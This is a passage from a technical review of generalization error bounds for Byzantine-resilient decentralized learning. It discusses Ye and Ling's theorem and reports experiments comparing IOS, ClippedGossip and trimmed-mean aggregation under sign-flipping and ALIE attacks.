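Without attackers, and with doubly stochastic averaging, ρ and χ are zero, so only the first term of the bound remains. That term does not depend on the network, and it goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Under attack, the other two terms remain however much data the peers have, and they depend on the network through ρ and χ.

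Ye and Ling's theorem gives an upper bound on the generalization error that stays above zero under attack. They conclude that the error cannot vanish, but an upper bound does not prove this. Their intuition is still plausible. They compare hostile messages to corrupted training examples that the peers can never completely remove, so the data the model learns from never fully represent the true distribution.

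The bound on generalization error grows logarithmically with the number of rounds for convex losses without strong curvature, and linearly for non-convex losses. Real generalization errors usually level off, as Ye and Ling acknowledge, so these bounds are informative only early in training.

One study tested IOS, ClippedGossip and the trimmed mean on ten peers, two of them Byzantine, with i.i.d. data. With a strongly convex loss, the generalization error was larger under attack than without one, and IOS did best. When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, sign-flipping was the most damaging attack. The trimmed mean and ClippedGossip had very large generalization errors and low accuracy from the beginning. Under ALIE, both IOS and the trimmed mean became unstable. The rules had performed similarly on i.i.d. data in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but that similarity did not carry over to this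 larger neural network.

In another test, IOS ran in a complete network with two Byzantine peers and 1,000 examples per honest peer, and the generalization error fell as the number of honest peers rose. In this network ρ is of order 2/N, so the term with ρN stays constant and only the first term shrinks.

A model can have a small generalization error and still perform badly. One that guesses at random does equally badly on old and new data, so its generalization error is zero. Ye and Ling leave analyzing both kinds of error together to future work. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the approach to peers with different data, where the choice of rule matters most.
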